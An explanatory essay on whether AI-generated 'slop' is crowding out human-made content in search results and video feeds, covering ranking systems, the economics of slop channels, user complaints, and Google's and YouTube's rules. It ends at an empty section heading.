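# Is AI-Generated Content Crowding Out Human Work in Search Results and Video Feeds, and Can Users Filter It?

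## What "crowding out" means, and how content reaches a results page or a feed

A generative model is a program that produces text, images, audio or video on request, after training on a very large amount of human work. OpenAI brought them to a mass public in November 2022 with the chatbot ChatGPT, a few months after the first popular image generators. Realistic video followed in 2025 with Google DeepMind's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2. Sora 2 has since closed, but Google has built Veo 3 into YouTube Shorts, YouTube's short-video section, so people can now generate a clip in the same app that will show it. Platform managers disagree on how to treat such content. Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, note that YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, made managing "AI slop" a priority for 2026, while a Facebook vice president, Jagjit Chawla, said that Facebook treats slop the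 same as content made by people.

Some people argue that AI-generated pages and clips are taking the places human work used to have in search results and feeds, along with the income from them. Others argue that ranking systems and payment rules leave most AI-generated content unseen, however much of it people publish.

AI-generated content is text, images, audio or video that comes mostly from a generative model. AI-assisted content is human work that a model edited or partly wrote. For example, a recipe that ChatGPT wrote from a one-line request is AI-generated, but a cook's own recipe is AI-assisted if ChatGPT only corrected the grammar. Many pages fall between the two, and researchers classify them differently, which affects their totals.

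### The word "slop"

"Slop" is a narrower word, and an insult. It meant soft mud in the 1700s and later anything of little value, according to Fortune's *The word of the year is slop, Merriam-Webster says* (2025). Li and Banks found uses of it on the forum 4chan from as early as February 2010, for films and other culture posters thought lazy and all alike. After image generators arrived, people began using it for AI-generated pictures.

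The AI sense of "slop" went mainstream in 2024. On 8 May the programmer Simon Willison adopted the word after seeing a post that likened it to "spam". Willison (2024), in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content*, wrote that "Not all promotional content is spam, and not all AI-generated content is slop." He reserved the word for content that is mindlessly generated and pushed on people who didn't ask for it. His example was a Microsoft travel guide that listed the Ottawa Food Bank as a tourist attraction. Within two weeks the Guardian ran an article on the word, quoting Willison (2024). A New York Times article in June, which Bach (2024) shared with a linguists' mailing list in *Slop*, applied the word to shoddy or unwanted AI content in social media, art, books and, increasingly, search results.

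Dictionaries disagree about whether slop has to be made by AI. Cambridge's definition, from June 2025, covers very low-quality internet content, "especially" when AI made it, so a person can make slop too. Merriam-Webster's, from December 2025, requires AI. Willison's *40 posts tagged "slop"* includes other definitions. One, from a Bluesky user, mentions neither AI nor quality and defines slop as whatever takes more human effort to consume than it took to produce.

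Readers also disagree about which texts count as slop. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues had three professional copy-editors judge the same 45 news articles and 10 short answers. The editors' agreement on whether a text was slop overall was close to chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11 for the three pairs. Kappa tends to be low when a label is rare, and the editors applied this one to only 36 percent of articles on average, but a measure that allows for rarity still gave only 0.07 to 0.21. They agreed much more about which passages were weak. Depending on the pair, 64 to 80 percent of the passages one editor marked in the articles overlapped with another's.

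Ordinary users conflate the two senses. Li and Banks sorted 516 posts and comments that mentioned AI slop on six Reddit forums. They classed 108 as being about visible faults, such as fused bodies and misspelt signs, and 35 as objections that no human had made the content. Another 68 expressed enjoyment. People who post about slop on Reddit are not a random sample of viewers.

The most workable definition of slop is low-quality AI-generated material made in bulk, usually to earn views or advertising money. This excludes a careful AI-generated short film, as well as a bad article that a freelancer wrote for a content farm, a site or channel that mass-produces material to attract traffic. A count of AI-generated pages therefore overstates the amount of slop, because it includes careful work. It also leaves out human-made junk, which content farms were producing before ChatGPT.

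### Three claims in one phrase

People who say that AI is crowding out human work may mean any of three things. The supply share is the proportion of everything published that is AI-generated. The exposure share is the proportion of what people see that is AI-generated. Displacement is the audience, income or output that human makers lose because of AI-generated material.

Suppose that 100 web pages explain how to descale a kettle, 60 written by AI and 40 by people. A search engine's first page of results has 10 slots, with human-written pages in the first nine and an AI-written page in the last. The AI-written pages' supply share is 60 percent, and their exposure share, counted by slots, is 10 percent. If 100 people search and each clicks on one result, most will click near the top. Suppose only one clicks on the AI-written page in the last slot. Counted by visits, the exposure share is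 then 1 percent. If the human-written pages would otherwise have received all 100 visits, displacement is also 1 percent.

Displacement can rise even if the slots don't change. In the example, the search engine could add a machine-written summary above the results, as Google does with its AI Overviews. If 40 of the 100 searchers read it and click on nothing, human authors get 40 fewer visits, even if their pages fill all ten slots.

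In video, by contrast, a single upload can get enormous exposure. Li and Banks describe a 60-second AI-generated melodrama about a family of cats that had drawn 186.5 million views. Whether it displaced anything depends on what those viewers would have watched instead.

That last question makes displacement by far the hardest of the three to measure. If human pages get *V* visits, and would have got *V*₀ without machine-written competition, displacement is (*V*₀ − *V*) / *V*₀. Site owners can get *V* from their server logs, but nobody can observe *V*₀, so researchers have to estimate it, for example from traffic to similar sites that a change did not affect.

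### From the open web to ten results

In the kettle example, the search engine simply favoured the human pages. Whether a real one does depends on how it chooses which pages to show. Google matters most because it handled about 89 percent of general searches in the United States in 2020. Microsoft's Bing, which also supplies results to Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, handled roughly 6 percent.

Google describes three stages of search to site owners. In crawling, a program named Googlebot discovers pages, mostly by following links from pages it already knows, and fetches some of them. In indexing, Google's software analyses each page's text, images and video, groups near-duplicates and picks one page to represent each group. Google does not guarantee that it will add a chosen page to the index, the database it searches, and it lists low quality as one common reason for leaving a page out. In serving,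 the software looks for matches when someone types a query.

The search index holds hundreds of billions of pages. For a common query, the software first retrieves tens of thousands of candidates, then scores several hundred of them closely, and shows about ten on the first page. A site that adds a million pages to the web therefore adds a million candidates for the same ten or so places.

Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* lists the factors used to rank pages. Google's software works out what the query means, including synonyms, then checks whether a page uses the same words and covers the subject. It looks for signs of quality, such as links from other prominent sites. Pages that load quickly and work on a phone have an advantage when other things are about equal. The software also uses the searcher's location and settings, and anonymised data on how earlier searchers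 interacted with results. The weights depend on the query, so freshness counts for more in a search for news than for a definition.

The page's own content may count for more than that list suggests. Judge Amit Mehta, ruling in the US antitrust case against Google, wrote that most of Google's quality signal comes from the web page itself, according to PPC Land's *Google court ruling reveals quality signals derived from webpage content*. Google's list doesn't include whether a person or a model wrote the page. A fluent machine-written page on the right subject can match a query as well as one written by a person, though it may struggle to attract links.

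A page sometimes needs very little help to rank highly in search results. In August 2024 Willison used Google's Gemini model to convert a research paper from PDF into a web page, and posted the link on a popular forum. Within hours his page was the third Google result for the paper's exact title. He then added a tag to keep it out of search results.

### How a feed picks the next video

A search starts from a query, while a feed relies on predictions of what the viewer will watch. According to YouTube, these recommendations account for more viewing on the site than either subscriptions or search.

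YouTube has changed what it tries to predict. In 2008 it ranked videos by overall popularity. It later relied on clicks, until it saw that people often clicked on a misleading title and left. In 2012 it added watch time, or how long people stay with a video, and total views immediately fell by 20 percent. It now also asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it has trained a model to predict the ratings that everyone else would have given. Regardless of these predictions, YouTube demotes videos that its classifiers mark as borderline, a category that covers harmful misinformation and other content that comes close to breaking its rules.

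The mix of signals depends on where the viewer is in the app. YouTube says the homepage relies mainly on watch history, while "Up next", the list beside a playing video, relies mainly on the video now playing. The system also uses what similar viewers watch. If people who watched video A also tend to watch video B, the system is likely to recommend B to someone who has just finished A.

TikTok works in much the same way, giving each video a score that estimates how likely a particular user is to interact with it. Finishing a longer video counts as strong evidence of interest, and being in the same country as the video's maker counts as weak evidence, according to TikTok (2023). The score does not directly include an account's follower count or past hits. YouTube similarly tells creators that it judges each video on fresh data, so one failure need not hurt the next upload. Both policies help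 newcomers, but they also help anyone who can generate a hundred clips for the price of filming one, since each clip gets its own chance and only a few have to catch on.

These systems have almost no information about the user of a new account. TikTok asks new users to choose some interests, such as pets or travel, and starts those who decline on a general feed of popular videos. Their first likes, comments and replays then begin to shape the feed. YouTube shows a nearly bare homepage, with a search bar and a menu, to users who have turned off watch history and have little earlier history. A researcher who opens a new account to see what a platform recommends therefore sees a starting mix, which may differ a good deal from the feed of someone with ten years of viewing history.

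Feeds also move away from the topics they start with. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel, 2025) analysed 685,842 videos from an audit that varied how long each one played. The audit covered the South China Sea dispute, Taiwan's 2024 election and general content, and the recommendations drifted steadily away from politics and towards entertainment. The study did not look at who or what had made the videos, but a drift towards light entertainment would favour the cat melodramas over a human-made documentary, however the melodramas were made.

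### Telling machine-made from human-made

Measuring any of these shares requires deciding which items a model made, and there are three ways to do so. An AI detector examines only the item itself. Some text detectors measure how predictable the wording is to a language model, since models tend to choose likelier words than people do, and others are trained on labelled examples. A watermark is a pattern that the generator adds as it makes the item, by tilting its choice of words or changing pixels too slightly for the eye to notice, and that matching software can find later. Watermarks identify only the output of generators that add them, and heavy editing can remove them. Provenance metadata is a signed record attached to a file. Under the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a camera, editing program or generator records what it did and signs the entry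 so that software can detect tampering. A screenshot doesn't keep the record, and most files never had one, so a missing record doesn't show whether a model made the item.

Most of the counting therefore falls to detectors, which make mistakes. Shaib and colleagues cite two, DetectGPT and Binoculars, with reported scores of 0.95 on a standard scale. This means that, given one machine text and one human text, the program rates the machine text as more machine-like 95 times in 100. Labeling single pages also requires a cut-off, which determines the detector's sensitivity (the share of AI-generated items it catches) and its false positive rate (the share of human items it wrongly flags). A stricter cut-off wrongly flags fewer human items but misses more machine text. On a web with no machine text at all, a detector with a false positive rate of 5 percent would still report that 5 percent of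 pages were AI-generated, so raw counts need correcting.

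## The case that machine-made material is crowding out human work

People who think AI-generated content is crowding out human work usually start with its cost. A six-hour history documentary once needed a scriptwriter, a narrator and an editor, but a software pipeline can now make one for about $60. But a results page still has about ten links, and viewers still have only so many hours in a day. Ranking software takes little account of who made an item, and a feed gives every upload its own chance to be shown. So whoever posts the most should get a growing share of a fixed amount of attention, even if each item is weak.

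404 Media's *AI Slop Is a Brute Force Attack on the Algorithms* compares posting AI slop to guessing a four-digit PIN by trying 0000, then 0001, and so on until one works. A slop maker doesn't need to know what viewers want and can post several times a day until the algorithm picks something up. One clip of a creature that turns into a spider and then a giraffe in a shopping mall had 362 million views. On this account, slop is aimed at the ranking software rather than at viewers, who see whatever the software promotes.

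### Why weak videos can win

Here is how this could work, using invented numbers. Suppose a video that catches on earns its maker $10,000 and any other video earns nothing. Human makers post 10 videos that cost $1,000 each, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of catching on. A slop channel posts 900 videos that cost $60 each, and each has a 1 in 100 chance. On average, one human video and nine machine-made ones catch on, even though each human video is ten times as likely to do so. The human makers spend $10,000 to earn $10,000, while the channel spends $54,000 to earn $90,000 and can afford to post more next month. If viewing time is fixed, the extra hits shrink everyone's audience, and the human makers lose money first because they were only breaking even.

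Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, gives a formal version of the argument. It covers any market where someone has to judge work without having seen how it was made. Cao compares work that took years of learning with cheap output that resembles it. Makers of either kind may use AI, and what separates them is the human learning behind the work. Let *g* be how reliably a check can tell the two apart, from 0 (no feasible method works) to 1 (the check is always right). Let Δ*q* be how much more the skilled work is worth, and *c* the cost of checking one item. Checking is worthwhile only while

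*g* · Δ*q* ≥ *c*

Better models lower *g*, because their output looks more like careful work. Once checking no longer pays, the judge stops and rewards everyone with the average value of the pool:

*p* = λ*q*ₕ + (1 − λ)*q*ₗ

Here λ is the share of skilled work in the pool, and *q*ₕ and *q*ₗ are the values of skilled and cheap work, say 10 and 2. When 80 percent of the pool is skilled work, every maker earns the average of 8.4, and a skilled maker with costs of 7 can keep working. When the share falls to 50 percent, the average drops to 6 and that maker quits. This lowers the average again, a process economists call adverse selection.

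Cao thinks the process has gone furthest on content platforms, because they reward watch time, clicks and shares regardless of how someone made the item. YouTube, for instance, has said that disclosing AI use does not limit a video's reach or its eligibility to earn money. But quality can still affect how well a video does, because one that people watch to the end does better than one they abandon, and makers aren't all rewarded according to the average quality of the pool. Cao's model fits best where viewers never find out that an item was poor, as with a smooth history video full of invented facts. Cao's evidence that checking fails comes mostly from other fields. An examination of 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, found at least 50 with fabricated citations, which three to five expert reviewers per paper had missed.

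Others doubt that slop only takes attention from human work. In *Why Slop Matters*, Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) argue that it keeps spreading because people want more niche material than human makers can afford to produce. Nobody will spend a week making a video on an obscure subject for 300 viewers, but a model can make one for almost nothing. Such a video has no human-made rival on its subject, though it still takes up some of its viewers' time. *Dream machine* (2026), an essay on the creative economy, goes further and proposes a "slop ceiling": audiences give their attention to meaning, so volume alone can't win it. The essay allows one exception, a future in which nobody can tell the audience from bots.

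### How a slop channel earns money

An operator turns a format that already draws views, such as a bedtime documentary or a cat melodrama, into a template. A generator then fills the template with new subjects, and software or a small team uploads the results in bulk, often to several channels at once. On YouTube, operators earn a share of advertising revenue. TikTok has a creator rewards programme, which Li and Banks describe as based mainly on virality, with a threshold of 100,000 views in the past 30 days as of August 2026. Text content farms use the same method but sell advertising on their own pages and depend on visits from search engines.

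AI video makers depend mainly on advertising, so they need more views to earn more. According to Creator Handbook, a publication for online video makers, they generally can't make money from sponsorships, merchandise and speaking fees as a known personality can.

Adavia Davis, a 22-year-old who left college in 2020, runs one of the better-documented operations. Roytburg (2025), in a profile of Davis for Fortune, describes five active channels that need about two hours of his time a day. The most lucrative, "Boring History", posts documentaries of up to six hours for people to fall asleep to. Software that his business partner built gets scripts and visuals from Anthropic's Claude, adds a British-sounding narrator from the voice generator ElevenLabs, and assembles the video. Davis gave Roytburg his monthly revenue and operating costs, which go mainly on small salaried teams, and said that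 his videos average about 2 million views a day. That is roughly 60 million a month, which gives the following accounts:

| | Lower monthly figure | Higher monthly figure |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Operating costs | $6,500 | $6,500 |
| Left over | $33,500 | $53,500 |
| Margin | 84% | 89% |
| Revenue per 1,000 views | $0.67 | $1.00 |

At those rates, a $60 documentary pays for itself after 60,000 to 90,000 views. The true figure may be lower, since a six-hour video can carry more advertisements than a short clip. Fortune checked payout records and screenshots of Davis's analytics, which were consistent with about $700,000 a year. But Davis is unusually successful, and he also sells an online course on the business.

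Some of his tactics have nothing to do with AI. He has flashed a spider on screen for a split second so that viewers rewind, and misspelt words so that they pause to correct him. AI let him make more videos. He told Roytburg that he was falling behind competitors who uploaded more while he waited for his scriptwriter. He also described a thoughtful Second World War channel, apparently a student's, that posted every other day until a media company moved into the niche with three videos a day. He put the cost of such a video at about $110, so keeping up would have cost more than $300 a day. Roytburg does not report whether the company used AI, so the story is evidence about volume rather than about machine-made video specifically.

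Davis's sleeping viewers complicate the idea that viewing time is fixed. Some would otherwise have played a human-made podcast or documentary, but others would have played nothing, and their viewing takes no audience away from human makers.

Smaller operators earn much less. ADM+S Centre's *Behind "AI slop"* (2026) summarises fieldwork in China, where some makers reported earning 2,700 to 7,000 Australian dollars a month and a typical maker could produce more than 50 videos a week. A maker with that income and output would earn at most about 12 to 32 Australian dollars a video. In the United States, a man who made 91 AI videos within two weeks told the Washington Post that he earned about $5,000 a month from TikTok, according to Slashdot's *Making Cash Off 'AI Slop'*.

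Some makers also sell lessons in the method. Tang and Wikström, researchers at Queensland University of Technology, interviewed a maker called Xiaonan who sells a tutorial titled "Side job, self-employed, high-paid". Many of his students are housewives, unemployed people and college students. Teachers like Xiaonan have a reason to make the trade sound profitable, so makers' accounts of their income need some caution. The video-editing company Kapwing has estimated that channels posting only slop together earn $117 million a year from advertising, but that is also an outside estimate.

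### What users complain about

Li and Banks sorted 516 Reddit posts and comments dated from January 2023 to 7 October 2025. These came from six forums, two about AI content generally and four about TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and Facebook. Li gave each item one or more codes and grouped the codes into themes, which Banks then reviewed and helped to revise.

*Defective, Amplified, Contested* reports 305 items in which people called the content itself defective, citing faulty images, incoherent plots, false facts or cruelty, such as cartoon kittens in a blender. In 110 items, people blamed the platforms for amplifying it. Reactions were mixed, with 103 items about resisting slop or assigning blame for it and 80 about enjoying it or missing the older internet.

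Some of these complaints match the economic argument closely. In 43 items people described feeds full of repetitive material, often from automated channels, and one person wrote that AI had made decent videos about real history almost impossible to find. But only 25 items raised wider harms to society, which included damage to the environment and to children as well as the crowding out of genuine creators. Most of these users were objecting to bad videos in their feeds, and few mentioned the effect on human creators.

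YouTube and other platforms offer buttons such as "Not interested" and "Don't recommend", but people in the study reported that slop kept coming back even after they pressed them repeatedly, in some cases hundreds of times. Some had erased a decade of viewing history to no effect. Li and Banks point out that the buttons let viewers adjust later recommendations and were never meant to exclude a whole category of video. The complaints come from people for whom the buttons failed, since satisfied users had little reason to post.

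Verasight's *AI on social media is a familiar sight for eight-in-ten Americans* (2026) reports a May 2026 poll of 1,000 US adults, in which 36 percent said they often saw AI on social media, 20 percent said always, and 16 percent said never or almost never. EMARKETER's *Consumers doubt AI content, raising brand trust stakes* reports a survey by the technology site CNET, in which 94 percent of US social media users thought they came across content that AI had made or changed, but only 11 percent found such content useful or entertaining. Half wanted better labels, and 21 percent wanted a total ban on AI-generated content on social media.

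These answers record what people believe they see, and many doubt their own judgement. Only 44 percent in the CNET survey were confident that they could tell real from AI-made content. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 US adults, which covered text as well as pictures and video, only 12 percent were, according to Search Engine Journal's *Pew: Most Americans Want AI Labels, Few Trust Detection*. Respondents will report too little AI if they miss convincing fakes and too much if they suspect every odd-looking clip.

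Part of the complaint is that viewers are unsure what is machine-made. O'Rourke (2026), in *Can You Identify AI Content?*, reports that 72 percent of the social media users CNET surveyed take steps to check images or videos, mostly by looking for odd shadows, hands or backgrounds. A co-author of the book *The AI Con*, in a post on the National Education Policy Center site, resents the mental effort of working out whether each advertisement or clip is synthetic. This is the burden of checking that Cao describes, and here it falls on the viewer, even when the clip turns out to be human-made.

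### The letter about children

The most organised complaint concerns children. On 1 April 2026 the advocacy group Fairplay sent an open letter to YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, and to Sundar Pichai, who runs its parent company, Google. News reports described the signatories as more than 200 experts, but Fairplay's *YouTube: Stop 'AI Slop' for Kids* (2026) lists 135 organisations and 102 individuals, including the American Federation of Teachers, the American Counseling Association and Jonathan Haidt, author of *The Anxious Generation*.

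The signatories asked YouTube to label all AI-generated content, keep it out of the YouTube Kids app and ban it from "Made for Kids" videos on the main site. They wanted YouTube to stop recommending it to anyone under 18 and to give parents a switch that blocks it even when a child searches for it. They also asked the company to stop investing in AI-generated videos for children, soon after Google invested $1 million in Animaj, a studio that makes them.

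According to Gioino (2026), in *AI 'slop' is flooding YouTube Kids*, YouTube's spokesperson, Boot Bullwinkle, replied that the company limits AI-generated content in YouTube Kids to "a small set of high-quality channels" and that parents can block channels. He added that, across the main site, YouTube labels the output of its own AI tools and requires creators to disclose realistic AI content. He said labels for YouTube Kids were in development but gave no date. Gioino also describes a New York Times investigation that found AI-generated videos throughout YouTube Kids, but Bullwinkle said the 15 channels the newspaper named were not on the app.

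Fairplay had already criticised the disclosure rule in its letter. Creators don't have to disclose AI in clearly unrealistic videos, including animation, according to The Star's *Advocacy groups urge YouTube to protect kids from 'AI slop' videos* (2026). That exempts most cartoons, and many of the children watching can't read a label. Rachel Franz of Fairplay told Gioino that YouTube seemed to act mainly on channels the press had exposed, although it had removed 150,000 videos after a 2017 scandal over disturbing children's content. After a purge of slop channels in early 2026, new ones appeared faster than YouTube could deal with them, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube is making AI labels easier to read (and applying them automatically)*.

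The letter also cites a figure for exposure, which most complaints lack. It reports that 40 percent of the videos YouTube recommended after popular preschool shows such as *Cocomelon* contained AI-generated content. This figure applies only to one young audience, and a video that contains AI-generated content may still be largely human work.

### Complaints, supply and exposure

The main weakness of the case is that complaints and supply figures don't measure what most people see. Someone who writes about slop on Reddit has already noticed it, and a survey respondent who answers "often" may mean three clips a day or thirty. If a channel uploads 50 videos a week, almost nobody may see 48 of them, and the brute-force argument itself assumes that most uploads fail.

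Search results on social platforms provide some evidence for this view. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), by Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, examined the top 30 results for 13 hashtags on TikTok and Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland. The researchers studied search because feeds depend heavily on what each user has already watched. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery, and accounts that mass-produce such content posted more than 80 percent of these. On Instagram, the researchers found only 13 posts with AI imagery. They chose the hashtags, which included #health, #history and #trump, and collected the data over a few days, so the TikTok figure doesn't represent the whole platform.

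*Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports data from a browser extension, made by the detection company GPTZero, that checks posts as its users scroll. Between July and October 2026, the extension flagged 18 percent of posts as AI across LinkedIn, Facebook, X, YouTube and Reddit. The rate was 42 percent on LinkedIn but only about 5 percent on YouTube. GPTZero has a commercial interest in high numbers, and people who install an AI detector are not typical users. Even so, the YouTube rate gives little support to the claim that AI is crowding out human work there.

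Defenders of this view can reply that even a low share of machine-made material may hurt human creators. In Cao's model, the creators with the highest costs leave first, and losing even a few viewers can push someone who barely breaks even into a loss. The harm may also be uneven. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) cites research by Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) in which creators who did not use generative AI lost the most viewer attention, while some who did use it cut their production costs.

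## The case that ranking and payment rules keep it in check

Google and YouTube argue that weak, mass-produced material is an old problem that they already have ways to deal with. *After One-Click Video* (2026) describes a listed company that, more than ten years ago, was already choosing subjects by their advertising price and filling templates cheaply. A rule against AI would have missed that company, and would punish a careful human creator who used a model for translation or editing. The platforms therefore say they judge quality, however the material was made. They also don't need to stop anyone from publishing, because bulk production is profitable only if some of the output gets both an audience and a payment, and the platforms control much of both.

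The hypothetical slop channel from the previous section spent $54,000 and earned $90,000. If YouTube withheld 40 percent of that revenue, the channel would only break even, so YouTube could miss most of the slop and still eliminate the profit. This is harder with very low-cost operations. With Adavia Davis's margins, YouTube would have to withhold 84 to 89 percent of his revenue before he lost money.

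The rules also cover only low-quality material. A competent AI-written page doesn't break them, but it can still take visits that would have gone to a human author's page.

### Google's rule against scaled content abuse

Google's guidelines for site owners used to forbid "automatically generated content". In April 2022 Google narrowed the ban to material meant to manipulate rankings, although that same month John Mueller, a spokesman for Google's search team, told site owners that machine-learning output still broke the guidelines. Google relaxed its position in February 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT came out. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse*, Google said it accepted appropriate use of AI but not automation used mainly to manipulate rankings.

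On 5 March 2024 Google stopped asking about automation at all. Its new policy forbids "scaled content abuse", which means generating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings rather than to help users. Google gives five examples:

- using generative AI to make many pages that add nothing for users
- scraping other sites or search results, then rewording or translating them
- stitching together passages from different pages
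- spreading the output over several sites to hide its scale
- publishing pages that make little sense but contain search keywords

Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) explains that it isn't always clear whether software alone produced a low-quality page. Under the old rule against automatically generated spam, an operator could have a person lightly edit machine text and then argue that it wasn't automatic. Under the new rule, a site with 5,000 near-identical pages, each on descaling a different kettle, is in violation whether ChatGPT or freelancers wrote them, but a repair shop can draft 20 guides with ChatGPT and correct them from experience.

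Cases in between are harder to judge because Google has never published a page count or publishing rate that triggers the rule, and it has to infer an operator's purpose from the pages.

Google enforces the rule partly through SpamBrain, a machine-learning spam system that demotes pages or drops them from results without notice. Staff can also review a site and impose a "manual action", which comes with a written notice and a right to ask for reconsideration. Google issued many manual actions in March 2024 to sites with excessive AI-generated and low-quality content, according to Practical Ecommerce's *Google Spam Policies, Explained*.

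The penalties can also cut off a site's income. Google bars its own advertisements from pages that break its search spam policies, and since December 2024 it has rejected ads that point to sites it removed from search through a manual action. Rijo notes that a site can therefore lose its search visitors, its Google advertising income and its ability to buy visitors through Google after one finding. This is the platforms' best argument that they can cut off the income of text content farms that depend on search traffic.

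In late November 2023 the marketer Jake Ward described a now well-known scheme to win search traffic for a startup called Causal. He had copied the list of pages on Exceljet, a spreadsheet tutorial site, and used AI to write about 1,800 articles on the same topics. Ward claimed 3.6 million visits, but Rijo reports that Causal's traffic fell from roughly 610,000 visits to 190,000 between early October and mid-December. Ward had publicised the scheme by then, so the case doesn't show whether Google's systems would have caught it without the publicity.

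In *New ways we’re tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024), Google forecast that its March 2024 changes, together with earlier work that began in 2022, would cut low-quality, unoriginal content in results by 40 percent. In April 2024, Google reported that the actual cut was 45 percent. It didn't give the starting level, so the figure could mean a fall from 20 results in 1,000 to 11, or from 200 to 110. The figure also includes low-quality content made by people. Ranking data from the search-analysis firms Ahrefs and Graphite are more direct evidence about AI-written pages.

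### Spam updates in 2025 and 2026

SpamBrain runs all the time, and Google announces a "spam update" when it makes a notable improvement to its spam detection. A core update, by contrast, changes how Google ranks pages in general. Google logged one spam update in 2025, which began on 26 August and took almost 27 days to roll out. It logged three more in 2026 by the end of August. The March update took under 20 hours, and the June and August updates each took between two and three days.

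Google did not disclose what any of the 2026 updates targeted (PPC Land, 2026), so outsiders have to infer it from rankings. For the long 2025 update, the search-data firm SISTRIX found changes smaller than ordinary daily fluctuations. The August 2026 update had a larger effect. Be Found Online's *Google August 2026 Spam Update Explained* (2026) cites figures from another data firm, SE Ranking. During the rollout, 16.7 percent of pages that had ranked in the top 10 for a search dropped out of the top 100 for that search, against 9.2 percent in a comparable period with no announced update. Some of the additional pages may have dropped for reasons unrelated to spam.

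*Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content* (Montti, 2026) describes reports that the August update caught mass-generated AI text. *Google's August 2026 Spam Update* (2026), by the search consultancy GSQi, examines four sites that collapsed. One combined template pages with AI-written text on a subject that can affect readers' health or money, and it lost its rankings for more than 200,000 searches. Another copied product data from Amazon to earn commission and padded the pages with text that a detector rated as almost certainly AI-written. It lost its rankings for more than 14,000 searches. GSQi looked for sites that had dropped, so these cases show that Google does demote such sites, but not how many it misses.

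Some plainly fake pages survived the June 2026 update. Fabricated earnings stories were still appearing in Google Finance, Google's stock-market service, 19 days after it finished. Google can also make such pages less visible without calling them spam. According to Taylor's *The Panda-Style Update Happened* (2026), sections of sites built from templates lost visibility in Google's November 2026 core update. "Panda" was Google's 2011 campaign against content farms.

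Search engines were already fighting spam before AI made text easy to produce. Fortune (2024) reported on a study of product-review searches that described a "constant struggle" between search engines and sites that try to rank highly to earn sales commissions. Google objected that the study covered only one kind of search and didn't reflect overall search quality.

### How YouTube decides who gets paid

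YouTube limits slop mainly by controlling which channels earn money. Channels share in advertising and subscription revenue through its Partner Program, which requires 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing over the past year, according to The Current, an advertising news site. A new slop channel therefore earns nothing from advertising at first. Once a channel meets the requirement, reviewers judge it as a whole. They can't watch every video, so they may concentrate on its main theme, its newest and most-viewed videos, the videos with the most watch time, and its titles and descriptions.

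On 15 July 2025 YouTube renamed its "repetitious content" rule "inauthentic content" and clarified that it covered mass-produced videos, which it said had never qualified for payment. A YouTube spokesperson called the change a "minor update" in Digiday's *YouTube’s AI slop crackdown has creators concerned, marketers cheering*. Some creators who used AI were alarmed, so YouTube's help account explained that channels using AI to improve their content could still earn money.

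YouTube's CEO, Neal Mohan, made reducing slop a priority in his annual letter of January 2026, *From the CEO* (2026). He argued that the company had learned not to impose preconceptions on creators, since some odd genres, such as videos of people playing games, later became mainstream. But he promised to reduce the spread of low-quality AI content by building on the systems YouTube uses against spam and clickbait, though he set no target.

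YouTube then rewrote its guidance, with effect from 16 July 2026, and described three kinds of content that can cost a channel its income:

| Category | What it covers | An example from YouTube | Does it apply without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic or repetitive content | Videos that look templated or feel interchangeable | Characters in the same situation again and again, with the same outcome | Yes |
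| Unsatisfying or off-putting content | Emotionally manipulative formulas, or shock for the sake of views | A series about animals in exaggerated distress | Yes |
| AI personas on sensitive topics | AI-generated "experts" on health, law, money or politics | An AI "doctor" who gives diagnoses | No |

A YouTube spokesperson said this was "not a new policy", according to Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026), but the written test did become somewhat stricter. The earlier wording let a channel earn money if the average viewer could clearly tell its videos apart, and YouTube now also asks that each video deliver "creative, educational, or other value".

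The new guidance explicitly allows creators to use AI to edit a script, make a background or draw a character they invented. TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026) quotes Matt Halprin, YouTube's head of trust and safety, as saying that the same tools could raise the output of good videos or produce "kind of content farming". Videos made for children must meet further standards, and those that are hard to follow may earn little or nothing. YouTube says this lack of clarity often results from mass production.

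### Demonetised videos stay online

A demonetised channel can no longer earn money, but its videos stay online. The penalties in YouTube's payment rules do not include removal from recommendations, so a demonetised clip can still appear in feeds and compete with human work. YouTube may even earn from it. According to The Current, YouTube has allowed advertisements on all videos since 2021, including those from channels outside the Partner Program.

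Demonetisation therefore reduces what viewers see only indirectly, by giving makers less reason to upload more videos. It works poorly on people with other income, such as Davis and the Chinese maker Xiaonan, who both sell lessons. It may also be temporary. Under a process YouTube introduced in 2024, some channels get seven days to appeal before they stop being paid, and can reapply after 90 days if the appeal fails.

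YouTube has a stronger rule for the worst cases. Its *Spam Policy* forbids using automated tools or AI to produce large volumes of similar videos with minimal changes. The policy's example is a channel that reuses the same music and repetitive AI images while a voice reads AI-written scripts. YouTube can remove such videos, issue strikes or close the channel.

In January 2026, YouTube closed 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views (Constantin, 2026, *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*). But Shorts alone averages 200 billion views a day, according to Mohan's letter, so it collects 4.7 billion views in about 34 minutes.

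Other big channels stayed up. Palazon, in *YouTube gets tough on "AI slop"*, found that the Indian channel Bandar Apna Dost, with over 2 billion views and estimated advertising revenue of about $4.25 million a year, still had more than 400 videos online. In March 2026, DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* described channels that covered war news with synthetic narrators and, in five cases, AI-generated newsreaders. At least one had left a chatbot's suggestions for further edits in its video descriptions. A reviewer could have spotted these in seconds, which suggests that nobody had checked the channel.

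### Human creators caught by the rules

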